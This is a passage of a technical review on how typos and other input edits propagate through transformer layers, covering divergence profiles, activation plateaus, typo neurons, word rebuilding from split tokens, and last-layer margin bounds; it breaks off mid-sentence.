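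The linear trend of LRD across layers also supports the division into two groups, as it is flat or downward in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B and upward in the other three models. Labiosa and colleagues also describe question-by-question profiles for typos, which don't fit the two labels neatly. In Gemma-2-9B, divergence shrinks through the middle of the network, rises mildly from layer 30 to layer 41 and jumps at the last layer. Qwen2.5-7B has a brief spike in layers 0 to 3 before its main rise in layers 20 to 28. Only Mistral's divergence builds up gradually throughout. Gemma-2-9B shows some late growth and Qwen2.5-7B some early suppression, so a model's group may depend on whether suppression or growth is larger.

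Gemma's jump at the last layer also affects its recovery rate, which would presumably be higher if measured one layer earlier. Last layers are unusual in many models. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) compares the hidden states entering and leaving each layer of open-weight models and reports that the last layer tends to change them much more than the middle layers do. That comparison is within a single run, so it does not show that two runs must separate there. But a statistic based only on the last layer may reflect that layer's unusual behavior more than the rest of the network.

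In Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the profiles hardly depended on the task. Labiosa and colleagues compared GSM8K with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. They made this comparison only in these two models, and the rank correlation between the profiles for different tasks was above 0.95. This is a weak test for Mistral, because a rank correlation uses only how the layers rank by value. Any two curves that rise steadily have a correlation of 1, even if one rises ten times as fast.

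The difference between the groups also appeared with three kinds of typo not used in the main analysis: inserted characters, swapped characters and neighbouring keys. The LRD at the last layer was between 0.016 and 0.023 in Phi-3.5 and between 0.066 and 0.105 in Llama-3. For each kind of typo, it was more than four times as high in Llama-3 as in Phi-3.5.

### Growth with model size

Each developer's models all fell into the same group, so the two shapes could reflect developers' choices more than general properties of transformers. Labiosa and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. They divided the average LRD in the deepest third of the layers by the average in the shallowest third.

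Cosine distance exaggerates the growth of small shifts, so the last column of the table shows the square root of the average ratio as a rough estimate of how much the relative shift grew.

| Model | Typos | Homophones | Average of six edits | Square root of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.65 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.19 | 2.24 | 2.90 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.20 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 2.0 |
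| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.44 | 1.28 | 2.08 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.90 | 3.25 | 5.29 | 2.3 |

The ratio rose with size for all six edits in both families. Homophones gave the lowest ratio in four of the five models, but it was still above 1, so their divergence also built up with depth. The growth looks more modest in the last column, where even Llama-3-8B's relative shift was only about 2.3 times as large in the deepest third as in the shallowest.

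The number of layers cannot explain the whole trend, since the 1.5-billion and 7-billion Qwen models both have 28. The 14-billion model has 48, so the step from 7 to 14 billion changes both depth and width. The Llama comparison is weaker because it has only two models, which come from different releases, and the smaller one has so few layers that each third covers only five or six. Labiosa and colleagues treat it as support for the direction of the trend and do not claim that the trend holds for transformers in general.

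A change in the geometry of the hidden states could produce the same trend. If the hidden states of different texts point in more similar directions in the early layers of large models than in those of small ones, any edit will produce a smaller cosine distance there, and the ratio will rise. Calculating the same ratio for pairs of unrelated questions would test this explanation. If that ratio also rose from 1.59 to 4.10, the trend would not reflect how the models process noise.

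### How the kind of edit changes the picture

Chan and colleagues applied their six kinds of edit to 300 Wikipedia passages. Besides negative log-likelihood, they measured how much each edit changed the model's continuation. This output change is the number of single-character or single-token edits needed to turn one continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The table gives their averages for the smallest GPT-2, whose negative log-likelihood on clean text is 3.92.

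| Edit | Output change at 5% | At 30% | At 50% | Negative log-likelihood at 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character substitution | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typo | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Token substitution | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Word substitution | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonym substitution | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
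| Shuffling | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

At 30% noise, random characters changed the generated text most, while random tokens raised the negative log-likelihood most. When character noise increased from 30% to 50%, the generated text changed even more, but the negative log-likelihood fell.

Negative log-likelihood mixes the damage to the model's predictions with the randomness of the inserted text, because GPT-2 is scored on the edited text, including the random tokens. If each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary is equally likely to be drawn, no model can average less than $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ on the random tokens. At a rate of 30%, they therefore contribute at least 3.2 to the total of 8.57. A random character comes from a set of fewer than a hundred, so a model that recognized the noise could average about 4.6 per character. This may be why heavier character noise becomes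 easier to predict.

The edits rank differently on the hidden-state measures. Across GPT-2's layers, character substitutions and keyboard typos produced the lowest CKA, while shuffling kept it comparatively high. At higher rates, character substitutions and typos lowered the intrinsic dimension in early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other edit did. One likely reason is that misspelled words break into short fragments that recur throughout the passage and have similar hidden states near the input, whereas random tokens come from all over the vocabulary. Tokens that an attacker selects with gradients lower CKA more than random tokens at the same positions.

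*Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, by emilyzfliu, a co-author of the study, tracked three of these edits through GPT-2 with a simpler measure, the cosine similarity at each position, averaged over 128 tokens. At low rates of random tokens or shuffling, similarity in the early layers was about 0.95. With random characters, it peaked at only about 0.7. As the rate of token substitution increased, similarity fell most sharply around layers 6 and 7. With half the tokens affected, it was roughly 0.60 to 0.70 for random tokens and 0.80 to 0.85 for shuffling.

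These numbers look different beside the similarity of unrelated words, which is already about 0.6 in GPT-2's layers 2 to 8. If half the positions in a shuffled passage hold a different word and the rest are unaffected, the average similarity will be

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

That is at the bottom of the range emilyzfliu reports. The shuffling result could therefore occur even if no word's hidden state changed, because the measure compares positions and ignores where each word went. Alleman and colleagues avoided this problem by restoring the word order. For random tokens, the same calculation also gives 0.8, but the measured similarity is lower. Either the hidden states of the unedited tokens changed as well, or random tokens, many of them rare, are less similar to the originals than ordinary words are to each other.

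The early value of 0.7 for character noise is also close to the value for unrelated words. Split words shift the later tokens, so the measure mostly compares different words. emilyzfliu writes that small character edits quickly move the model into "a different tokenization regime", but also warns that the positions do not line up. A cosine of 0.7 could therefore mean either that the model processes the misspelled text very differently or that it processes nearly the same text a few positions later.

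*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) also examines shuffled text, but counts features instead of measuring distance. At each layer, it trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Text shuffled word by word activated more features than normal text, and the excess was greatest in the middle of the network, averaging 81 extra features at layer 9. This peak doesn't conflict with the other profiles, because the number of active features can fall in later layers while the distance between the runs keeps rising.

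Comparing model families shows more clearly that the measures disagree. Chan and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models with the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Random tokens at a rate of 30% raised the negative log-likelihood of the GPT-2 models by 0.86 less than that of the Qwen models. Yet the intrinsic dimension changed more in the GPT-2 models, and the generated text changed by almost the same amount in both families. About 0.3 of the 0.86 difference arises because Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large, which makes a random token harder to predict. The rest may reflect real differences between the families or their different tokenizers and sizes. With character noise and typos, however, intrinsic dimension in the early layers rose more in the Qwen models.

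### Whether the profiles agree

The table compares the distance profiles and includes the experiment in which Jaca and colleagues added a tiny vector to the embeddings.

| Study | Model | Edit | Distance | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT | One similar token | Euclidean, all tokens | Rises, then falls at the last layer |
| Alleman and colleagues | BERT and four others | Reordered words | Standardized Euclidean, words matched | Rises early or late, depending on the edit |
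| emilyzfliu | GPT-2 | Random tokens, characters or shuffling | Cosine at each position | Rises, mostly in middle and late layers |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | Six kinds of noise | Cosine, averaged states | Rises |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Gemma-2-9B | Six kinds of noise | Cosine, averaged states | Starts high, then falls |
| Jaca and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Tiny vector added to embeddings | Euclidean, one token's change | Rises early, stays level, falls at the end |

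Longer hidden states alone don't explain why divergence rises with depth in most of these models. BERT's normalization limits the states' length, Alleman and colleagues removed its effect by standardizing, and cosine distance doesn't depend on it.

Averaging over tokens is harder to rule out. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that an ordinary typo rotated the hidden state they measured by 43 to 56 degrees at the edited token, and that the effect fell below 15% within about ten tokens. They saw this pattern in recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A rotation of 43 degrees is a cosine distance of 0.27, several times the LRD that Labiosa and colleagues report for whole questions. Most of a typo's effect is therefore local, and the averaged state shows only a small part of it.

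A 5% rate of character noise changes roughly a quarter of the words, so most tokens are within ten tokens of an edit. Suppose that only the edited quarter have moved in an early layer, and that by a late layer the rest have moved 30% as far as the edited ones. This spread raises the LRD by a factor of about 1.3 if all the shifts point in unrelated directions, and by a factor of 3.6 if they all point the same way. Most models in the late-accumulation group have ratios within or close to that range. Spread alone could therefore explain anywhere from a small part of late accumulation to, in some models, nearly all of it.

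Other papers avoid averaging across tokens by looking at a single token. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the last token and scores each layer by the distance between the average clean state and the average state with typos, relative to how much the states vary within each group. This finds layers where typos push hidden states in a common direction. If each typo moved the state equally far but in a different direction, the two averages could coincide, and the score would be near zero even if the LRD were large.

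Labiosa and colleagues used the same measure and edits for all five models, so the split between the two groups of newer models can't be a simple artifact of the measure. The general design of the layers doesn't explain it either. Phi-3.5 has 32 layers of essentially the same type as those in Llama-3 and Mistral, yet its profile is closer to Gemma's. Unlike these three models, Gemma-2 normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, but that cannot explain Phi-3.5's profile.

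The embedding tables might explain part of it. Suppose an edit moves the average embedding by 1 in each of two models, at right angles to its original direction. In the first model, the average embedding has length 3, so the LRD at layer 0 is 0.051. In the second, all the embeddings share a large component and their average has length 10, so the LRD is 0.005. If both models have an LRD of 0.02 at the last layer, the first appears to suppress 61% of the divergence and the second appears to amplify it fourfold, even though the edit moved both average embeddings by the same distance.

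Differences in the embeddings cannot fully explain the two shapes, because Llama-3 and Phi-3.5 also differ at the last layer. But hidden states there may also share large components, to a different degree in each model. Dividing each model's LRD by the LRD of unrelated questions at the same layer would make the models comparable. Until someone does this, the two shapes are better evidence of how cosine divergence changes across layers than of how strongly each model's layers suppress noise.

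The hardest results to reconcile come from the Qwen family. The DeepSeek model that Jaca and colleagues studied is a further-trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The length of the difference stayed roughly level in its middle layers, but Labiosa and colleagues found that cosine divergence in Qwen2.5-1.5B increased from about the midpoint of the network. Adjusting for the growing length of the hidden states would probably widen the disagreement.

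Three differences between the experiments could be responsible. Jaca and colleagues followed a change at one token, so their curve would miss much of any spread to other tokens that raised the average over a whole question. Their change was also far smaller than a typo, and a typo may push later layers out of the range where they respond almost linearly. DeepSeek's additional training may also have altered the profile. Running typos and tiny embedding changes through both models, with separate curves for edited and unedited tokens, would show which of these differences matter.

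## How trained models absorb small changes

A typo changes hidden states in every layer, yet most single typos leave the answer correct, so something in a trained model must keep much of the change from affecting the output. Some researchers study this by replacing a hidden state with an artificial vector and measuring how far they can move that vector before the output changes. Others give the model misspelled or split words and look for the layers that recover the intended word.

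### Mixing the hidden states of two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, start with two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in". They run both and store the last token's hidden state after the first layer, $h_A$ and $h_B$. Then they run prompt A again, replace that hidden state with a mixture of the two, and let the remaining layers finish. The change in the output is

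$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(h_A) - F(h_A + \alpha(h_B - h_A)) \rVert$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the way from A to B, and $F$ runs the remaining layers and returns the last token's final hidden state. They compute this for 50 values of $\alpha$ and plot $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, which starts at 0 and ends at 1.

For the prompts about the house and two other dissimilar pairs, Qwen2-0.5B's plot stayed flat, jumped sharply and then flattened again. It would have been a straight line if the layers responded in proportion to the change. For the house prompts, the gap between the scores of the top predictions, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues conclude that each prompt lies in a stable region, a part of the space of hidden states within which small changes barely alter the output. Other papers call the flat stretch around a single hidden state an activation plateau. Hundreds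 or thousands of gate values in the last feed-forward network changed sign while a mixture crossed one boundary between stable regions, so these regions are much larger than those in which the same neurons stay active.

For three pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one in "a cloud of dust", the line was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in the same region. However, dividing by $d(1)$ removes the size of the total change in output, so a straight line shows only that the output changed at an even rate. The two prompts share a stable region only if the total change was also small. In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller, possibly because more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts. If so, a larger model may be less likely to absorb the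 change when a word is replaced with a near-synonym.

The jump became sharper with model size in both Qwen2 and OLMo (a family of open research models), from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This comparison used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. OLMo models with random weights gave almost straight lines, and the jump sharpened as training progressed. In this larger experiment, the two passages also differ before the last token. At $\alpha = 1$, the last token's hidden state comes from passage B, but later layers still attend to the earlier tokens of passage A, so the end point is a hybrid that no text would produce.

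Replacing the hidden state after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, rather than after layer 1, made the curve smoother but left a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### How plateaus form

Plateaus also appear when the change points in a random direction. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated an early hidden state of GPT-2 towards random directions without changing its length. In their example, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no plateau when they started from a random vector instead of a hidden state produced by text.

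Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 starting points of each kind. They also built artificial hidden states from features learned by a sparse autoencoder, matching some of the statistics of real ones. The plateaus around real hidden states were flatter than those around the artificial states or random vectors. When they moved a real hidden state towards another real one, the output changed fastest after a shift of about 21 units on average, compared with 26 for shifts towards random vectors. A typical hidden state at that layer has a length of about 56, so the plateaus extend a considerable distance.

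In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim traced where plateaus arise in GPT-2 Large. They mixed two prompts in much the same way, then measured how far the resulting hidden state $x$ lay from each prompt's own hidden state at every later layer:

$$\frac{\lVert x - x_A \rVert}{\lVert x - x_A \rVert + \lVert x - x_B \rVert}$$

This ratio is 0 at prompt A and 1 at prompt B. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the replacement and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

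To find out which part of a layer produced the plateaus, they froze either all the attention outputs or all the feed-forward outputs at their averages over the mixtures. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the feed-forward networks removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalization still had plateaus. The norm of the feed-forward network's Jacobian was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary. A Lyapunov exponent for the relative distance would therefore be negative on a plateau and positive at its edge. The feed-forward networks pull most mixtures towards whichever prompt is nearer, and only those close to the boundary move apart.

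The detailed evidence comes from one model and a few example pairs, so the share of prompts with plateaus is unclear. Some pairs in GPT-2 Large had nearly straight curves.

### Whether some directions break a plateau sooner

Plateaus could reflect a general tolerance for noise, or the model could respond earlier to changes that carry meaning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this with contrastive directions, each the average difference between the hidden states for at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They expect such a direction to lie close to a feature, a direction the model uses to represent the concept.

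They rotated the last token's hidden state at an early layer towards a contrastive direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the response as the distance the hidden state moved at the second-to-last layer. They took the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which this response crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response of the less responsive direction.

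They then rotated the hidden state towards mixtures of the two directions and fitted an exponent $p$ to the resulting angles:

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the breaking angles for the two pure directions, and $\alpha$ is the angle for the mixture. The proportions are set by $\varphi$, which runs from 0° for only the first direction to 90° for only the second. If $p$ is 2, mixtures have no disadvantage. If $p$ is very large, the model responds only when the change along one of the directions crosses that direction's threshold.

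With equal sensitivities, $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$. An even mixture has $\varphi = 45°$, so the sine and cosine of $\varphi$ are both $1/\sqrt{2}$, and the equation becomes

$$2\left(\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p = 1, \qquad \frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

The ratio is 1 when $p$ is 2. When $p$ is 2.4, it is about 1.06, so an even mixture must be about 6% larger than a pure change to break the plateau. If each pure direction breaks it at 40 degrees, the mixture breaks it at about 43. The largest possible ratio, for an infinite $p$, is 1.41.

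The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the last column calculated from the average exponent in the same way.

| Directions | Average $p$ | 95% interval | Extra size for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions optimized for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Averaged differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
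| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The median exponent for contrastive directions was 2.30. The averages stayed only slightly above 2, between 2.24 and 2.63, when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the distance measure and the threshold. This range also held for five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. As they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2.

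Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main model belongs to the family that Janiak and colleagues found to be an exception. The results may differ because Janiak and colleagues measured at the last layer, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided as atypical. The tests also differed, since one mixed two prompts and the other rotated a single hidden state.

### Error correction and other explanations

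Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expected these results from the theory of superposition, which describes how networks represent more features than their hidden states have dimensions. In superposition, the features' directions are only nearly at right angles, so an active feature produces small false readings along many others. These errors would add up if every layer passed them on, so the theory predicts that a network computing with such features must suppress small readings and keep large ones.

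Cubing each reading shrinks 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves 1 unchanged. If a change of length 0.5 lies along one feature, cubing reduces it to 0.125. If it is an even mixture of two features at right angles, each reading is 0.354, which cubing reduces to 0.044, and the combined length is 0.0625, half as much as for the single feature. A network that corrects errors this way has plateaus, and a mixture must be larger than a change along one feature to move off them. With $p = 2$, by contrast, a network cannot favour a large number of overlapping features over their mixtures.

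As a check, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured $p$ in a small artificial network with known features. It was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The exponents in language models could therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the real features. But the small network uses a cubed tanh activation function, which suppresses small values by design. The test shows that the method can detect error correction, but not whether language models use it.

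The same results could have other causes. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report pointed out that a model that behaves correctly should give similar outputs for similar inputs. If it also represents information along particular directions, plateaus and sensitive directions follow without any superposition. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary, but he later lost confidence in the report's comparison of directions because a better baseline might explain most of the difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention the possibility that later layers move unusual hidden states back towards the range that real text produces, whether or not features have fixed directions.

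Finding $p$ close to 2 along a language model's true features would be strong evidence against the account, but nobody has a confirmed list of those features. Finding the same exponents in a network without superposition would suggest that they have another cause. High exponents along directions that are not features would also weaken the case, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim may have found some. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest $p$, and some of these did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

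### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Typos allow a more direct test, because the model should recover a known word. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan", and looked for neurons in the feed-forward networks that respond specifically to misspellings. They averaged each neuron's activation over the important words in the definition and the positions of the answer, then calculated

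$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where $s_n$ is the average activation of neuron $n$ on each version of the text. The split version is their correctly spelled control, so a neuron that responds to any broken word gets a low score. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% typo neurons.

All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also had many in the last fifth of the network, while Gemma 2 had many in the first fifth and few at the end. This matches their divergence profiles, which peak early in Gemma 2 and late in the other two families. But a neuron can respond to a typo without repairing it, so the late neurons in Llama and Qwen might be active only because the difference between the runs is large there.

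Switching the neurons off helps distinguish these possibilities. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Model | Typo neurons off, clean text | Typo neurons off, one typo | Random neurons off, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 13 | −1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 | 23 | 8 |
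| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7 | 11 | 0 |

Typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But switching them off reduced accuracy more on misspelled text than on clean text in only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, which suggests that repairing typos is not their main function. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process grammar and word forms in general. The team ran each experiment once, and in Gemma 2 9B switching off random neurons raised accuracy by as much as switching off typo neurons lowered it.

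When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo, it had more typo neurons between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network than when it failed. In the 9B and 27B models, wrong answers came with more typo neurons in the earliest layers. Some of Gemma's early typo neurons may therefore be a sign of damage rather than repair.

The results for attention heads are harder to interpret. The heads that changed most in response to typos spread their attention more widely on text with typos than on clean or split text. Switching off the most affected 1.5% of heads hurt Gemma 2 2B more than switching off random heads, but hurt the 9B and 27B models less. In most Llama models and the larger Qwen models, either choice reduced accuracy to below 20%, too low for a useful comparison. One of the selected heads in Gemma 2 9B normally detects sentence boundaries, and typos seem to disrupt it.

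### Rebuilding words from fragments

The ability to reassemble split words helps a model handle typos, though misspelled words are much harder to recover than correctly spelled ones. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the entry in the embedding table closest to the last fragment's hidden state was the original word. By layer 15, it was for more than 80% of the words. When they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter to create a typo, the share peaked at only about 40%.

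Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how models join the fragments of a split word. They measured the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine divergence) between the hidden states of the last fragment and the intact word at the second-to-last layer. For the 20% of words with the highest similarity in Llama 2 7B, the split and intact versions gave the same top prediction for the next token 78% of the time. For the lowest 20%, they did so 24% of the time. Divergence tracks the output well here, but they measured it near the end of the network, at the position where the model predicts the next token. Divergence averaged over a whole question at a middle layer may not track the output as closely.

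The effect of splitting a word depends on where the split falls. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model made almost the same predictions as for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated "d" as the start of a new word.

Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching, which copies part of one run into another. They paired splits with the same last fragment, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", which the model rebuilds well, and "err" and "or" for "error", which it rebuilds badly. Copying the second layer's attention output at "or" from the successful run into the other moved the hidden state 53% of the way to the successful word's. For pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved it only 1% of the way, while copying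 the feed-forward output moved it 53%. Attention therefore carries information from the first fragment to the last, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last fragment's vector.

The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested. Models that encode positions by rotating the attention vectors, as Llama does, took 1 to 5 layers to close most of the gap, while models with a learned vector for each position took 5 to 10. A linear predictor could also identify successful rebuilding early, using hidden states from one of the first layers of Llama 2 7B. Its AUC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. The AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing would give 0.5. Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of words, which makes the task easier. The predictor also forecasts similarity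 to the intact word, not whether the model answers questions correctly.

Word rebuilding seems to be gradual rather than a snap to a stored word. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the second layer's feed-forward output up from zero to its normal size, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without a plateau or a jump. This is compatible with the finding that feed-forward networks create plateaus, because plateaus build up over many layers and scaling one output may never reach a boundary. But it suggests that plateaus and word rebuilding are partly separate processes.

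Rebuilding the original tokens early appears to matter more than rebuilding them eventually. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split whole questions into single characters and counted how many of the original tokens could be recovered from the hidden states. The table shows their results on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions.

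| Model | Accuracy lost, percentage points | Tokens recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.8 | 69.9% |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. It recovered only about a quarter of them in its early layers and most of the rest in the middle and late layers. Accuracy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues removed each recovered token's direction from the hidden states from an early layer onwards, but changed little when they started the removal at a late layer. An early start also changes more layers, which could account for some of the gap, but the small effect of a late start suggests that the model had already used the words by then. Preventing characters of the same word from attending to each other in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy.

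### Plateaus alongside growing divergence

Plateaus and word rebuilding both suggest that layers reduce small differences, yet in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 the divergence caused by noise grows towards the last layer. Differences between model families cannot explain this conflict, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are closely related to the Llama-3 and Mistral models where divergence grows.

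Some experiments show growth and others absorption partly because they measure differences on different scales. Suppose the hidden states of two prompts, A and B, are 10 units apart in an early layer and 200 apart in a late one. If a mixture of the two starts 1 unit from A and ends 6 units from it, its distance from A has grown sixfold but has fallen from 10% to 3% of the distance between the prompts. A plot of divergence shows the growth. The plateau experiments show absorption because they divide by the distance between two prompts or set the threshold as a share of a large response. The same can happen with cosine distance if unrelated prompts also separate in angle with depth.

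Text edits may also be too large for a plateau to absorb. In Heimersheim and Mendel's GPT-2 example, the plateau ended at about 40 degrees, while David and colleagues measured 43 to 56 degrees at the edited token. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models, layers and directions differ, but they suggest that a typo can cross a boundary that a small injected vector would not reach.

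The location of the change also matters. Plateau experiments usually replace the hidden state of the last token, so the change can't spread to other tokens in the prompt. An edit in the middle of a question changes hidden states that every later token can attend to at every layer.

An edited text also produces a real hidden state, whereas the mixtures and random shifts in these experiments mostly produce vectors that no text would. Real hidden states tend to have the flattest plateaus around them, so the edited word may well have its own plateau. Later layers would then preserve the model's interpretation of the edited word as firmly as that of the original, even if the new interpretation is wrong.

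## When the size of a divergence could determine failure

A transformer turns its last-layer hidden state into scores with a single matrix multiplication, so we can work out exactly which differences between the clean and edited runs change the answer. The same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee for earlier layers.

### At the last layer

Suppose the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option in a multiple-choice question. Let $h$ be the clean run's hidden state at the position where the model answers, after the final normalization. The output matrix holds a vector of weights for every token, so the right answer $y$ gets the score $w_y \cdot h$ and a rival $j$ gets $w_j \cdot h$. The margin is the difference between the two:

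$$m = (w_y - w_j) \cdot h$$

If the edit changes the hidden state to $h + \delta$, the margin becomes $m + (w_y - w_j) \cdot \delta$. The rival therefore wins when

$$(w_j - w_y) \cdot \delta > m$$

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the rival cannot win if

$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{m}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the safe distance for a given rival. The prediction cannot change if the hidden state moves less than the smallest of these distances, which need not belong to the rival with the second-highest score. For example, a rival with a margin of 2 and a weight difference of length 1 has a safe distance of 2, while one with a margin of 3 and a weight difference of length 3 has a safe distance of 1.

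Beyond the safe distance, whether a divergence causes failure depends on its direction. For example, if $w_y - w_j = (1, 0)$ and $m = 2$, the safe distance is 2.

| Change in the hidden state | Length | New margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 2 | Right |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 5 | Right |
| (−1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| (−2.5, 0) | 2.5 | −0.5 | Wrong |

The longest change does nothing, and a change a quarter as long flips the answer.

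Direction matters even more in a real model. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries, typically only 1/64 of the length of a random change lies along any given direction. A random change would therefore typically have to be 64 times as long as the safe distance to put a particular rival ahead, and half of all random changes would raise the margin instead. An attacker who finds an edit that moves the state straight towards the rival needs to move it only just beyond the safe distance.

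Some directions hardly affect the scores directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports such directions in GPT-2's output matrix and finds neurons that write almost only to them. These neurons make the hidden state longer, so the final normalization shrinks its other components. All score differences then shrink by roughly the same factor, which narrows the margin but leaves the ranking unchanged.

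The safe distance also has a version for cosine distance. RMSNorm gives every hidden state of $d$ entries the length $\sqrt{d}$ before it applies its learned scale. If we count that scale as part of the output weights, $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ equals $2d$ times the cosine distance, so the rival cannot win if the cosine distance is below

$$\frac{m^2}{2d\,\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert^2}$$

This holds only for the hidden state at the answer position. LRD averages over all tokens, so even a very small LRD cannot rule out a flip.

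### Equal distances with opposite effects

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, prove that knowing how much a difference grows is not enough either. They take the difference $\delta_a$ that enters a group of layers and split the difference $\delta_b$ that leaves it into two parts:

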